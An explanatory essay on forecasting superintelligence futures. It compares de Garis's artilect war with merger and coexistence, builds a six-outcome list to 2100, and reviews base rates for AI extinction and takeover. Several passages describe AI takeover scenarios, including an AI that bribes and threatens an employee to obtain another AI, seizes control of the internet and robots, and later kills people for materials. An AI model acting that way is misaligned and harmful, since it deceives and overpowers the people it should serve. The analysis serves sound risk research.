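# The artilect scenario compared with merger and coexistence: how to weigh three futures for superintelligent AI

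## What the artilect, merger and coexistence scenarios say

The artilect scenario is Hugo de Garis's forecast for the second half of the 21st century. De Garis, an Australian researcher who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, expects humanity to learn how to make machines vastly more intelligent than any person. He calls these machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He thinks people will split over whether to build them, and that the dispute will end in a war that kills billions. The best short statement of the forecast is *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

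Two other scenarios compete with his. In the merger scenario, people keep a substantial share of power by joining with the machines, either through brain implants or by copying their minds into computers. In the coexistence scenario, most people live alongside the machines in largely unmodified bodies, and their interests are secure.

All three scenarios concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026 the word has also had a much broader official meaning in the United States. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with no change in what the term covers. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the underlying statute, which covers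 any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, plausibly including a spam filter. De Garis and the writers who disagree with him all meant the older, narrower sense.

### De Garis and his machines

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and earned undergraduate degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He left Australia in his twenties, lived in England and Belgium, did computer work for industry, and at forty went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in AI. He then spent eight years doing brain-building research in Japan, followed by posts in Brussels, Utah and China. In 2008 he was directing the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, which had four years and 3 million yuan to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, adds that de Garis retired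 in 2010 and took up pure mathematics and mathematical physics.

De Garis (1989) made this forecast early in his career, in *What If AI Succeeds?*. He expected the question of which species should dominate the planet to govern 21st-century politics, and he asked for a world conference on it. World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, says he "apparently" coined "artilect".

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis bases his argument that artilects are possible on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He reasoned that if the doublings continue, a single atom will store a single bit (a 0 or a 1) by about 2020. A hand-held object contains roughly a trillion trillion (10^24) atoms, so it could hold 10^24 bits. If each atom can also flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second), the object could perform about 10^40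 bit operations a second. He calls this device an Avogadro Machine.

For comparison, he estimates that the brain's connections carry up to 10^16 bits a second. This assumes 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections to other neurons, and up to 10 bits a second per connection.

| System | De Garis's total, in bit operations a second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^16 | 1 |
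| Hand-held artilect | 10^40 | 10^24 |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10^52 | 10^36 |

These numbers are rough. An object of 10^24 atoms that each flip 10^15 times a second would perform 10^39 flips a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10^40. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) gave 10^55 for the asteroid, a thousand times his later figure, although the atom count in that article implies only 10^51. These discrepancies do little to weaken his point, since even 10^51 is 10^35 times the figure for the brain.

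An asteroid-sized computer would also need a way to avoid overheating. Ordinary computing gives off heat when it discards information, and de Garis says that at atomic scale this heat would make the circuits explode. He therefore relies on reversible computing, which preserves information and, on his account, generates no heat, so a computer could be a solid block of any size. Engineers would build the parts with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). To organise the parts, they would imitate the way an embryo grows from one cell, and they would breed designs by trial and selection because nobody could design something so complicated by hand. De Garis also expects artilects to be quantum computers, which could be far faster than conventional ones on some problems.

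This multiplication gives only a speed, and de Garis concedes that speed alone doesn't make a mind. In the 2001 article he wrote that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he called them prerequisites. The 2008 paper notes that the top supercomputers of the day were already close to his figure for the brain, yet were far from intelligent by human standards. To get from speed to intelligence, he expects molecule-sized robots to explore the living brain, neuroscientists to work out how its circuits produce intelligence, and engineers to copy the method.

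De Garis (2001) supports this with an existence proof in *The Artilect War*, a book manuscript with the same title as the paper. Every pregnancy assembles molecules into an intelligent, conscious creature, so science should eventually be able to do the same. This is a fair reason to think human-level machines are possible, but no reason to think that 10^24 times the bit flips would yield 10^24 times the intelligence, and he offers no rule for converting one into the other.

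His predicted date, 2020, also passed without an Avogadro Machine. A physical limit can hold even if engineers reach it late or never, so the missed date counts mainly against his timetable. In 2023 he still expected AI to overtake people within the foreseeable future, according to Index's *Az emberiség túlélése a tét*, a Hungarian report on an interview with him. In it, he described systems like ChatGPT as idiot savants that produce text without any broad understanding of the world.

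### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expects the argument to start with household robots. As each year's model turns out cleverer than the last, owners will begin to wonder where the improvement will stop, and the public will then divide.

The Cosmists, named after the cosmos, want to build artilects. They argue that a human being lives only some eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars, and that it would be a tragedy to freeze evolution at the human level. For many of them, the project would be a kind of religion that a scientist could hold. By de Garis's definition, Cosmists know that artilects might exterminate humanity and accept that risk. They would also have powerful allies with commercial and military motives, including what he expects to be the world's largest industry and the American and Chinese defence ministries, neither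 of which would dare let the other get ahead.

The Terrans, from "terra", the earth, want nobody to build artilects because of the risk. An artilect that came to regard people as pests could easily wipe them out, and no one could be sure that it wouldn't, particularly if engineers had bred it by selection and did not understand its workings. The only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build one. De Garis thinks Terrans who reason like this will come to see it as reasonable to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. They would also have to act before artilects exist, because afterwards it would be too late to fight them.

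The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this would end the quarrel, but de Garis calls that naive because it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate. He illustrates the Terran reaction with a mother who adds a grain of sugar, fully engineered at the atomic scale, to her newborn's brain. The grain would have trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain, so only about a trillionth of the child's mental capacity would be used for human thoughts, and the rest for something alien to the mother. To a Terran, she has killed her baby and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". The Terrans would therefore count Cyborgs among their enemies, and seeing more and more of them would bring the war closer.

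De Garis then predicts that the conflict will move from party politics to assassinations and sabotage, and finally to a Terran first strike and a Cosmist counterattack. He estimates that billions would die, which he calls "gigadeath", by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon.

De Garis does not fully side with either camp. In the manuscript he calls himself publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He wanted to raise the alarm while humanity could still choose to stop people like him, but he kept building artificial brains, arguing that machines below the human level would be useful for decades. He wrote that he would be proud to die as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrified him.

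### Who kills whom

In de Garis's forecast, billions of people die in a war between humans. The Terrans attack early so that they never have to face a mature artilect, so the machines at issue mostly don't exist yet when the war starts. He writes in his manuscript that humanity "goes to war against itself" to escape the risk of annihilation by artilects. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said, "I reject the Terminator scenario, where it's humans versus machines." He argued that people would become frightened before the machines got really smart.

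Extermination by artilects is a separate danger from the war, which the Terrans fight to prevent it. De Garis is much less sure of extermination. The manuscript describes the war as "almost certain", but he claims only that nobody could rule extermination out. Artilects might kill people deliberately, the way someone swats a mosquito. They might also kill people unintentionally, and for Vice he imagined artilects that get rid of oxygen because they decide it is bad for their circuitry. Either disaster could happen without the other, since the Terrans could win the war in time to prevent extermination, or the Cosmists could build artilects unopposed and the artilects could then exterminate humanity.

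Retellings tend to confuse the war between human factions with a war between humans and artilects. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, the British philosopher David Pearce (2020) describes de Garis as prophesying a gigadeath war between artilects and biological humans, which the machines win before they colonise the cosmos. He leaves out the Terrans and Cosmists. Index's article first attributes the billions of deaths to a conflict between humans and AI, and only later explains that both sides in the war are human. Danaylov (2012) describes the sides correctly. De Garis is partly to blame for the confusion, since "The Artilect War" sounds like a war against artilects, and in his favourite slogan he asks whether we are building gods or our "potential exterminators".

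Because of such retellings, "artilect scenario" has also come to mean a superintelligence that kills people in vast numbers. The phrase now covers two claims, that people would kill each other over AI and that AI would kill people, and evidence for one may not support the other.

Pearce's essay is still useful for its vocabulary. He sorts the possible futures under three labels:

- **Replacement**: machine intelligence supplants biological humanity.
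- **Fusion**: people join with the machines, through implants or by moving their minds into computers.
- **Co-evolution**: people remain biological but rewrite their own genes and minds, with ever smarter software as a tool.

Pearce classes de Garis's scenario as replacement, along with a version that involves no war. This version comes from the mathematician I. J. Good and, more recently, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They picture software that improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and far surpasses human abilities within months, or perhaps minutes. In their view, high intelligence can serve any goal. Their stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them, including people, without any hostility.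 According to Pearce, MIRI considers an unfriendly machine the most likely result.

Researchers would call the paperclip machine misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. A program that merely makes mistakes is not misaligned in this sense. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world against human wishes. Misaligned AI may be too weak to take over, and a takeover need not kill everyone, or even most people. The Terrans fear a takeover that ends in human extinction.

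### Merger and coexistence

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is the best-known advocate of merger. He starts from much the same trend as de Garis, the exponential growth of computing power, which he generalises into a "Law of Accelerating Returns". In Pearce's summary, brain implants will let people fuse their minds with AI, and by around mid-century people will be able to reverse-engineer the brain. Scanning and uploading come next, in which a machine records the structure of a particular brain and a computer runs a working copy of it. The distinction between biological and non-biological machines then more or less disappears, and a person who exists as software need not die when their body does. De Garis's Cyborgs want much the same thing. Kurzweil and de Garis debated the prospect in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist.

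Superintelligent machines could coexist with people either because they were designed to leave people secure or because they were inclined to. MIRI hopes to make the first possible, under the name of safe or friendly AI. Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is to have the machine pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes would then agree. Pearce asks who would reconcile the wishes that don't agree. On the second, de Garis grants that artilects might respect people as their parents and treat them well, and objects only that nobody could count on it. Artilects might also go elsewhere. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, an early internet post, compared de Garis with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had suggested that AIs in space would leave the earth alone for some time.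 Finney called the resulting stability temporary.

Pearce himself bets on co-evolution, in which most people edit their genes until they are superintelligent. This differs from coexistence, where most people go on living in largely unmodified bodies, and from Kurzweil's merger, where people move into computers. Pearce believes that such a move is impossible. A brain binds the activity of some 80 billion neurons into a single experience, and he conjectures that it does so through quantum effects that ordinary digital computers cannot use in this way. If he is right, an uploaded mind would not be a mind, and digital AI would never reach superintelligence in his sense, which includes a mastery of conscious experience. Merger and replacement would therefore both fail. He thinks future instruments could test the idea, but admits that for now it is "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

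Pearce writes that the greatest threat to civilisation is still men waging war on other men, with AI as their newest and perhaps most powerful weapon. This threat is much closer to de Garis's prediction than the war Pearce attributes to him.

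## Define outcomes that do not overlap

A forecaster comparing the artilect scenario with merger and coexistence has to give each a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100% only if every possible future is counted exactly once. The three scenarios, as their advocates describe them, don't meet this condition.

The three futures overlap. Kurzweil would say that a baby with an engineered grain in its brain has merged with AI, whereas de Garis, in his interview with Vice, called such a child an artilect. The same child would count towards merger in one forecast and towards artilects in the other. A war could also be followed by a merger, in which case both forecasts would be correct.

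The three futures also omit some outcomes, such as a century in which nobody manages to build superintelligence, or one in which machines take all the power but leave people alive.

The three futures also have no common deadline. De Garis puts the artilect war late in the 21st century, Kurzweil expects the decisive brain science by around mid-century, and coexistence has no date. Forecasters therefore need to set a date for judging arrangements like the one Finney described, in which AIs in space leave the earth alone for some time. Such an arrangement would count as coexistence early on, but there might be no humans left later.

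### Six outcomes by 2100

Three questions are enough to build a better list of outcomes: who holds power, how many people die and who causes their deaths, and what happens to the survivors. The deadline is the end of 2100, which covers the full period in which de Garis predicted his war would happen.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Deaths, and by whose act | The survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over AI | Anyone | At least a billion people, killed by other people in a war over AI | Any fate |
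| Mass killing by AI | Usually AI | More than half of the people then alive, through AI | A minority, or nobody |
| AI rule with most people alive | Misaligned AI holds effectively all of it | Half or fewer, through AI | Alive but powerless |
| Merger | People joined to AI, or running as software, hold a substantial share | Too few for war or mass killing | Some or all enhanced or uploaded |
| Coexistence | People, or AI that people accept | Too few for war or mass killing | Mostly unmodified, with secure interests |
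| No superintelligence | People | Any number, from other causes | Any fate |

War and mass killing are events, and they count if they happen at any time before the deadline. The other four outcomes are states of the world at the end of 2100. One future can still match several rows, so the table needs a tie-breaking rule. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also has overlapping categories and puts each case in the earliest one that fits. The same rule works here, so each future belongs in the first row it matches.

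A war over AI is a war about whether to build it, or about who may own or control it. This definition covers more than a war between Terrans and Cosmists. It includes a war between two states over which will reach superintelligence first, but not a border war fought with AI-guided drones. Both sides must also be under human control. If an AI commands one side, the deaths that side causes count as deaths through AI.

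The two death thresholds differ a lot, which matters when comparing the two probabilities. The threshold for de Garis's war is a billion deaths, which is lenient given that he predicted billions. The other threshold is half of humanity, or more than four billion people at today's population. An AI that killed two billion people while seizing power would therefore count under "AI rule with most people alive", while a human war over AI with the same toll would count as the war de Garis predicts.

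The list bases its boundary for AI rule on the definition of takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. That definition excludes power that the AI gains by trading with people, if it largely keeps its side of the deals. It also excludes worlds where digital post-humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. The list counts those worlds as merger, and it counts power gained through fair deals as coexistence, provided that most people stay largely unmodified and secure.

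Nobody can measure power in percentages, so "a substantial share" is a matter of judgement. A reasonable test is whether the other holders of power have to bargain with the merged people. "Joined to AI" should mean that the AI does a large part of a person's thinking, so someone who only carries a phone would not count.

A small group of people could keep a superintelligence obedient and use it to rule everyone else. This future still fits none of the outcomes. The machine has not taken over, the rulers need not have merged with it, and most people are alive but not secure, so calling it coexistence would be perverse. It belongs in a remainder category, along with catastrophes that people cause for other reasons after superintelligence exists. The six probabilities should therefore add up to a little less than 100%, or much less if the forecaster thinks such a dictatorship is likely.

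### Hard cases

Suppose machines take over and keep people in a shelter. Redwood Research considers an AI that cares only very slightly about human survival and might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive this way. If most of the people alive at the takeover end up in the shelter, the outcome is AI rule with most people alive, however bleak their lives are. If the machines keep ten thousand people and the rest die, it is mass killing, though not extinction.

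The list adopts the Redwood essay's rule for uploading. An upload does not count as a death if the person gives informed consent or would be fine with it on reflection. Any other upload counts as a death, including one that the person would reject because of what happens to them afterwards. Under this rule, if all eight billion people upload willingly, nobody has died, and the outcome depends on who holds power. It is merger if the uploads hold a substantial share, and AI rule if misaligned AI has seized power and merely stores them. The rule leaves open whether the upload is the same person, which Pearce would deny.

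Under Redwood Research's definition, a person has died if someone changes them without informed consent into an extremely different person, or in a way they would consider about as bad as death. The essay's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. This counts as mass killing, even though everyone's body would still be alive. Without this rule, a takeover could be classed as coexistence if the AI made people like it. Ordinary persuasion and entertainment do not count as killing unless they change people as drastically as the rewiring would.

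A birth rate that falls to zero under benevolent AI is harder to classify. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and declining birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral or conceptual failing. Redwood Research does not count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to die out. Nobody has been killed, so the six-outcome list classes the case as coexistence if people are secure and accept the arrangement, and as AI rule if misaligned machines hold the power. People would also still be alive at the 2100 deadline, since a last child born in 2060 would be only forty. Even secret sterilisation would count only as AI rule. This is a weakness of counting deaths, and a forecaster who cares whether the species survives after 2100 needs a separate question for it.

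A war over AI that kills a billion people and ends in merger counts as war, because war comes first in the table. De Garis's forecast of a war would have been correct in that case. This ordering means that the merger probability leaves out mergers that follow a war, and the mass-killing probability leaves out any killing by AI that follows one. To get the total chance that AI kills most people, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that it does so after a war, and add the two.

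Critch and Tsimerman tell a story that tests nearly all of these rules. A social media company's AI bribes and frightens an employee of another firm into handing over a copy of a more general AI, and the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of people accept them as the new government and fight a global war against those who refuse, and a large portion of humanity dies. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with the AI systems that placate them. Later, when the machines no longer need workers, they harvest the biosphere, including the people, for materials.

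The story's final outcome counts as mass killing by AI because one army answers to the AIs, so the people it kills die through AI. The story resembles de Garis's war in that both armies contain people. If 2100 arrived during the pleasant interval, the outcome would instead count as AI rule, as long as the AI side had killed no more than half of humanity.

### How existing lists divide the future

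Two computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sorted futures mainly by how far the technology goes and whether people like the result:

- **AI-Fizzle**: AI runs out of steam and disappoints, somewhat as nuclear power did.
- **Futurama**: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, remains a tool, and does mostly good.
- **AI-Dystopia**: the technology is much the same, but it brings mass surveillance and job losses, and rulers no longer need people who might refuse an order.
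- **Singularia**: AIs that improve themselves act towards people like benevolent gods.
- **Paperclipalypse**: AIs of that kind wipe people out, through hostility or indifference.

This separates the technical question from the question of who benefits. But Aaronson and Barak accept that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. AI stays short of superintelligence in three of the five worlds, so the six-outcome list puts all three in a single row. There is no separate world for a war over AI or for merger. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither.

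Aaronson and Barak took the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds for an open problem in the theory of computation. His worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. Aaronson and Barak say that theirs are not exhaustive, that the real future may be a mixture, and that humanity could move from one world to another. They also set no date, so forecasting sites chose their own. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses 1 January 2050, whereas Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* leaves the decision to its moderators' opinion in 2150. Singularia stood at 20% on Metaculus and 38% on Manifold, but forecasters on the two sites were answering different questions.

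The physicist Max Tegmark gives a longer list of twelve "aftermath" scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line. Tegmark draws much finer distinctions about who governs whom. An AI may run society openly (Benevolent Dictator), hide so well that many people doubt it exists (Protector God), do little except prevent a rival superintelligence (Gatekeeper), or keep some people like zoo animals (Zookeeper). In Enslaved God, people confine the AI and use what it makes for good or ill. Tegmark also distinguishes ways that superintelligence might never be built, including a surveillance state that bans the research and a return to Amish-style life.

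Tegmark's scenarios can fit both merger and coexistence. In Libertarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights. A war over AI that left survivors would fit none of the scenarios, because Self-destruction requires extinction. These would be faults in a forecasting tool, but Tegmark had another purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Survey* (2017) describes the scenarios as covering "the coming millennia" and asks readers which they would prefer.

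Critch and Tsimerman cover a much smaller field, but they include every event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort these events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was states, other institutions, individuals or AI. Their list separates killing by people from killing by AI more clearly than any other list here. But it leaves out every future with many survivors, such as one in which a war kills three billion of eight billion people.

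Their story about institutions comes closest to the artilect war. Robotics companies build fleets that can supply and defend themselves, governments try to regain control over the companies, and one company releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine as leverage. Both sides are human and are fighting over who controls the machines, but the story has no Terrans trying to stop the machines from being built at all. In their story about states, AI is a weapon rather than the subject of the dispute. Leaders program rigid "red lines" into drone fleets, and one border violation triggers the next until nearly everyone is dead.

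| Outcome by 2100 | Aaronson and Barak | Tegmark | Critch and Tsimerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over AI | None | None | Killing by institutions, as in their story |
| Mass killing by AI | Paperclipalypse | Conquerors; Zookeeper, if most people die | Unintentional killing; killing by AI |
| AI rule with most people alive | None | Zookeeper, if most people live | Outside their scope |
| Merger | Spread over three worlds | Libertarian and Egalitarian Utopia, if cyborgs or uploads have real power | Outside their scope |
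| Coexistence | Singularia, if people accept it | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Gatekeeper | Outside their scope |
| No superintelligence | AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia | 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction | Killing by states or individuals, if it comes first |

The classification of Tegmark's other two scenarios depends on their details. Enslaved God counts as coexistence if the controllers leave people secure and belongs in the remainder if they don't. In Descendants, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, which is the same case as the falling birth rate.

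### Why a detailed forecast is less probable

The rows are deliberately vague about how each outcome would happen, but de Garis is specific. Besides the party politics, the assassinations and the first strike, he expects a world government by mid-century, which the Terrans seize in a coup before beginning a purge.

Each added detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to come true in full. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first:

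P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because the probability of A is multiplied by the probability of B given A, which is never more than 1. If, for illustration, de Garis's story has seven parts and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^7, or about 21%. "Some war over AI kills at least a billion people" must be at least as probable as his version and is surely more so, because such a war needs neither a world government nor a party of Terrans.

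People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which psychologists call the conjunction error. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension, although the second cannot be more probable than the first. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists, explains that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

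The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when questions are about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with this approach but much less with Gigerenzer's wish to overturn the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that asking about frequencies has a large effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A forecaster can use this method by imagining a hundred versions of this century, counting those with a billion-death war over AI, and then counting how many of those include a Terran coup.

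Multiplying can also mislead in the other direction. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won. A 50% chance at each of six stages multiplies to about 1.6%. But the stages are not independent, because a candidate who has survived five of them is probably strong enough to survive the sixth.

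The same goes for the artilect war. If people are already assassinating the heads of AI companies, then a war is much more likely than it looked before the first killing, and it could happen without several of de Garis's stages. Multiplying the probabilities of his stages gives a fair estimate for his whole story, but too low an estimate for a war over AI in general. A forecaster may also find in a vivid story a route to war they had overlooked, which is a good reason to raise the estimate for the broad outcome, though the estimate for the story itself must stay lower. Kurzweil's sequence of implants, brain scanning and uploading should be treated the same way, since merger could happen through implants alone.

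## Find starting probabilities in past cases

Once the six outcomes are fixed, a forecaster needs a starting probability for each. The standard method is to collect similar past cases and count how often they ended a certain way. Forecasters call the collection a reference class and the frequency a base rate. For example, a car insurer estimates a new customer's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents.

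Counting past cases often produces better forecasts than thinking hard about the case at hand. *The outside view*, a guide to the method, uses big projects to explain why. A project can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and a planner who works through the details will overlook most of them. The record of earlier projects already includes such surprises. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, given equal skill, a forecaster who uses past cases is much more likely to reach a realistic estimate. Philip Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

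No past case involves a superintelligence. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), therefore collected events that its arrival would loosely resemble. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, and he means a superhuman kind.) For each class he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control, or both. These are his figures for the first fifty years, with his weighted averages in brackets:

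| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% (6.7%) | Near 0 to 50% (6.0%) |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% (0.005%) | No estimate |
| States and corporations | No estimate | 4.7% to 50% (20%) |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3% to 17.8% (13.7%) |
| Product defects | Near 0 to 58.5% (2.3%) | No estimate |
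| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.10% (0.07%) | 34.3% to 69.3% (30.5%) |

### What the classes contain

**Newly dominant species** get the most weight. After humans spread around the world, about 50% of megafauna (large animal) species died out, along with 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species). But humans may be an exception. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape ever caused an extinction, so he also divides the 50% by the eight living great ape species, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The answer depends on whether a superintelligence would be more like a human or an average ape. He concedes that humans are also the most intelligent species, which suggests that the higher figures may be the relevant ones. But he also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much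 cleverer.

Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AI would act. He estimates that within fifty years AI could perform as many computations as all humans had performed by the time the megafauna disappeared. He gives half the weight to this computational timescale and half to a biological one, in which practically no extinctions occur in the first fifty years.

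**Known extinction threats** include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. The highest probability, 0.056%, comes from extrapolating from the death tolls of past bioterrorism to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the danger from AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard and a machine that pursues goals might do it on purpose.

**States and corporations** are on the list because they combine many minds and so are, in a sense, already more intelligent than any individual. US government spending is 44% of GDP, and corporations hold more than half of the world's assets. The top of the range is much less convincing, because it counts the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state as a resource that states control, and then halves the figure to allow for time.

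**Product defect** rates depend heavily on the definition of a defect. In the American data Freitas-Groff uses, manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years, but only 8.2% for a fault that could kill. He finds this class uninformative because a fault that kills a driver is very different from one that kills everybody.

He trusts the record of **AI systems to date** even less as a guide to extinction, because AI had killed very few people and none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data. The control figures also contain an error or an omission, because they are all above 34% but their average is given as 30.5%.

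Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He averages the classes in two ways. A geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03% because a few tiny estimates pull it far down. An ordinary weighted average, in which the largest estimates count most, gives 4%. For AI control of present human resources, his range is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%.

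His method covers the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so his figures for 2070 assume that somebody builds it. To use them for the six outcomes, a forecaster has to multiply them by the chance that superintelligence arrives and adjust for the later deadline of 2100.

### Counting the inventions that might have killed everyone

If none of the past inventions that once looked capable of ending humanity did so, the raw base rate is zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* applies the same reasoning to human extinction in general and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. But a short run of safe inventions can't show that the next one is safe, just as three heads in a row can't show that a coin has no tails.

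Freitas-Groff deals with this by using a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard starting assumption about an unknown rate. It has the same effect as adding half an extinction and half a survival to the historical record. If *k* of the *n* inventions caused extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Since *k* is zero, this becomes 0.5 / (n + 1). He also works out how high the true rate could be before a record this clean would have less than a 1% chance of occurring. That limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). His results imply counts of roughly 7, 9 and 81:

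| What he counts | n | Estimate for the next invention | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past inventions, if as many looked threatening as emerging ones do now | 7 | 6.25% | 48% |
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 40% |
| Individual threatening inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |

All three rows cover the same history, but the first estimate is ten times the last because Freitas-Groff groups the inventions differently. A flat prior, which adds one whole extinction and one whole survival to the record, would also change the estimates, raising 6.25% to 11% and 0.61% to 1.2%.

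Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same weakness. Tom Davidson based his on the track record of technological development, treating each stretch of research as a trial that might succeed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending largely on what counts as a trial and how fast research resources grow.

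Freitas-Groff regards his extinction figures based on inventions as something like an upper bound, because the calculation starts at 50% and ignores all other evidence, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The figures could still be too low, because the formula treats all inventions as equally dangerous, whereas *Extinction of the human species* argues that further breakthroughs will probably make weapons more devastating than those of the last century.

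### Control is likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff was surprised by how far his control figures exceeded his extinction figures. He explains the gap by saying that people and their organisations have taken a very large share of the world's resources, while inventions have repeatedly transformed the world without ending humanity. Among the six outcomes, past cases therefore give much more support to a future in which people lose power than to one in which they all die.

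The gap is less reliable than it looks. Part of it comes from classes that count towards only one of the two averages. Asteroids and other known threats lower the extinction average, while states and corporations raise the control average. Of the three classes with figures for both, past inventions and AI systems to date have much higher averages for control, but the species class, which Freitas-Groff trusts most, has nearly equal averages of 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control. Control should still be more likely than extinction, because an AI that deliberately killed everyone would nearly always end up with whatever people had owned, and it could also take those things without killing everyone.

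AI systems could also control resources without people losing power. In the comments on the forum version, *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that the 5% to 60% is the share of the value of civilisation's future that will depend on what AI systems do. If people decide how those systems use their resources, AI could be extremely important while people remain autonomous. His rough guess was that AI will erode human autonomy over 10% of the future.

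That 10% is a better starting point for an AI takeover than his control averages, although it is a share of the future and only loosely a probability. For extinction, a forecaster could start anywhere up to about 4%. The starting figure for mass killing should be somewhat higher because it also includes disasters that leave survivors.

### Precedents for elimination, merger and coexistence

The megafauna extinctions are the clearest precedent for elimination. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survived. They blame humans, because earlier ice ages were just as severe but caused no comparable loss of large animals, and because the extinctions came at different times on different continents, often when the local climate was stable. However, *Warming, thresholds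 and extinctions* still treats the relative roles of people and climate as extensively debated. If climate did much of the damage, the species class overstates the harm a more intelligent newcomer does.

The losses were worst where humans arrived suddenly. Freitas-Groff puts them at 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, against 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their relatives for much longer. He calls this a four- to sixfold difference, though the midpoints of his ranges differ by a factor of about four. If the analogy holds, a superintelligence that appears abruptly is much more dangerous than one that develops over decades.

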